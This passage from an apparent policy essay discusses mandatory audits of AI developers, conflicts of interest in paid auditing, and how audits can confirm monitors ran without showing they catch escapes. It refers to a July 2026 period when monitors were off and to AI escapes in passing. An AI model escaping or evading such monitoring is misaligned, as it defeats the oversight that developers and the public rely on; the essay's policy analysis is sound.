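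Laws that require audits would remove some of the bargaining, because a company could no longer decide whether to let outsiders in. Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. Much would still depend on who chooses and pays the auditor and how much of the result the public can read. Financial auditing shows the danger of companies paying their own auditors. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a separate board to inspect auditors.

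An audit can also cover less than the public assumes. An auditor could confirm that a company ran its monitors on every job, followed its release rules and reported its incidents on time. That would have been valuable in July 2026, when the monitors were off. But it would not show that the monitors catch most escapes, just as a perfect record of confiscating shoes would not have shown that screeners could recognise a bomb in one.
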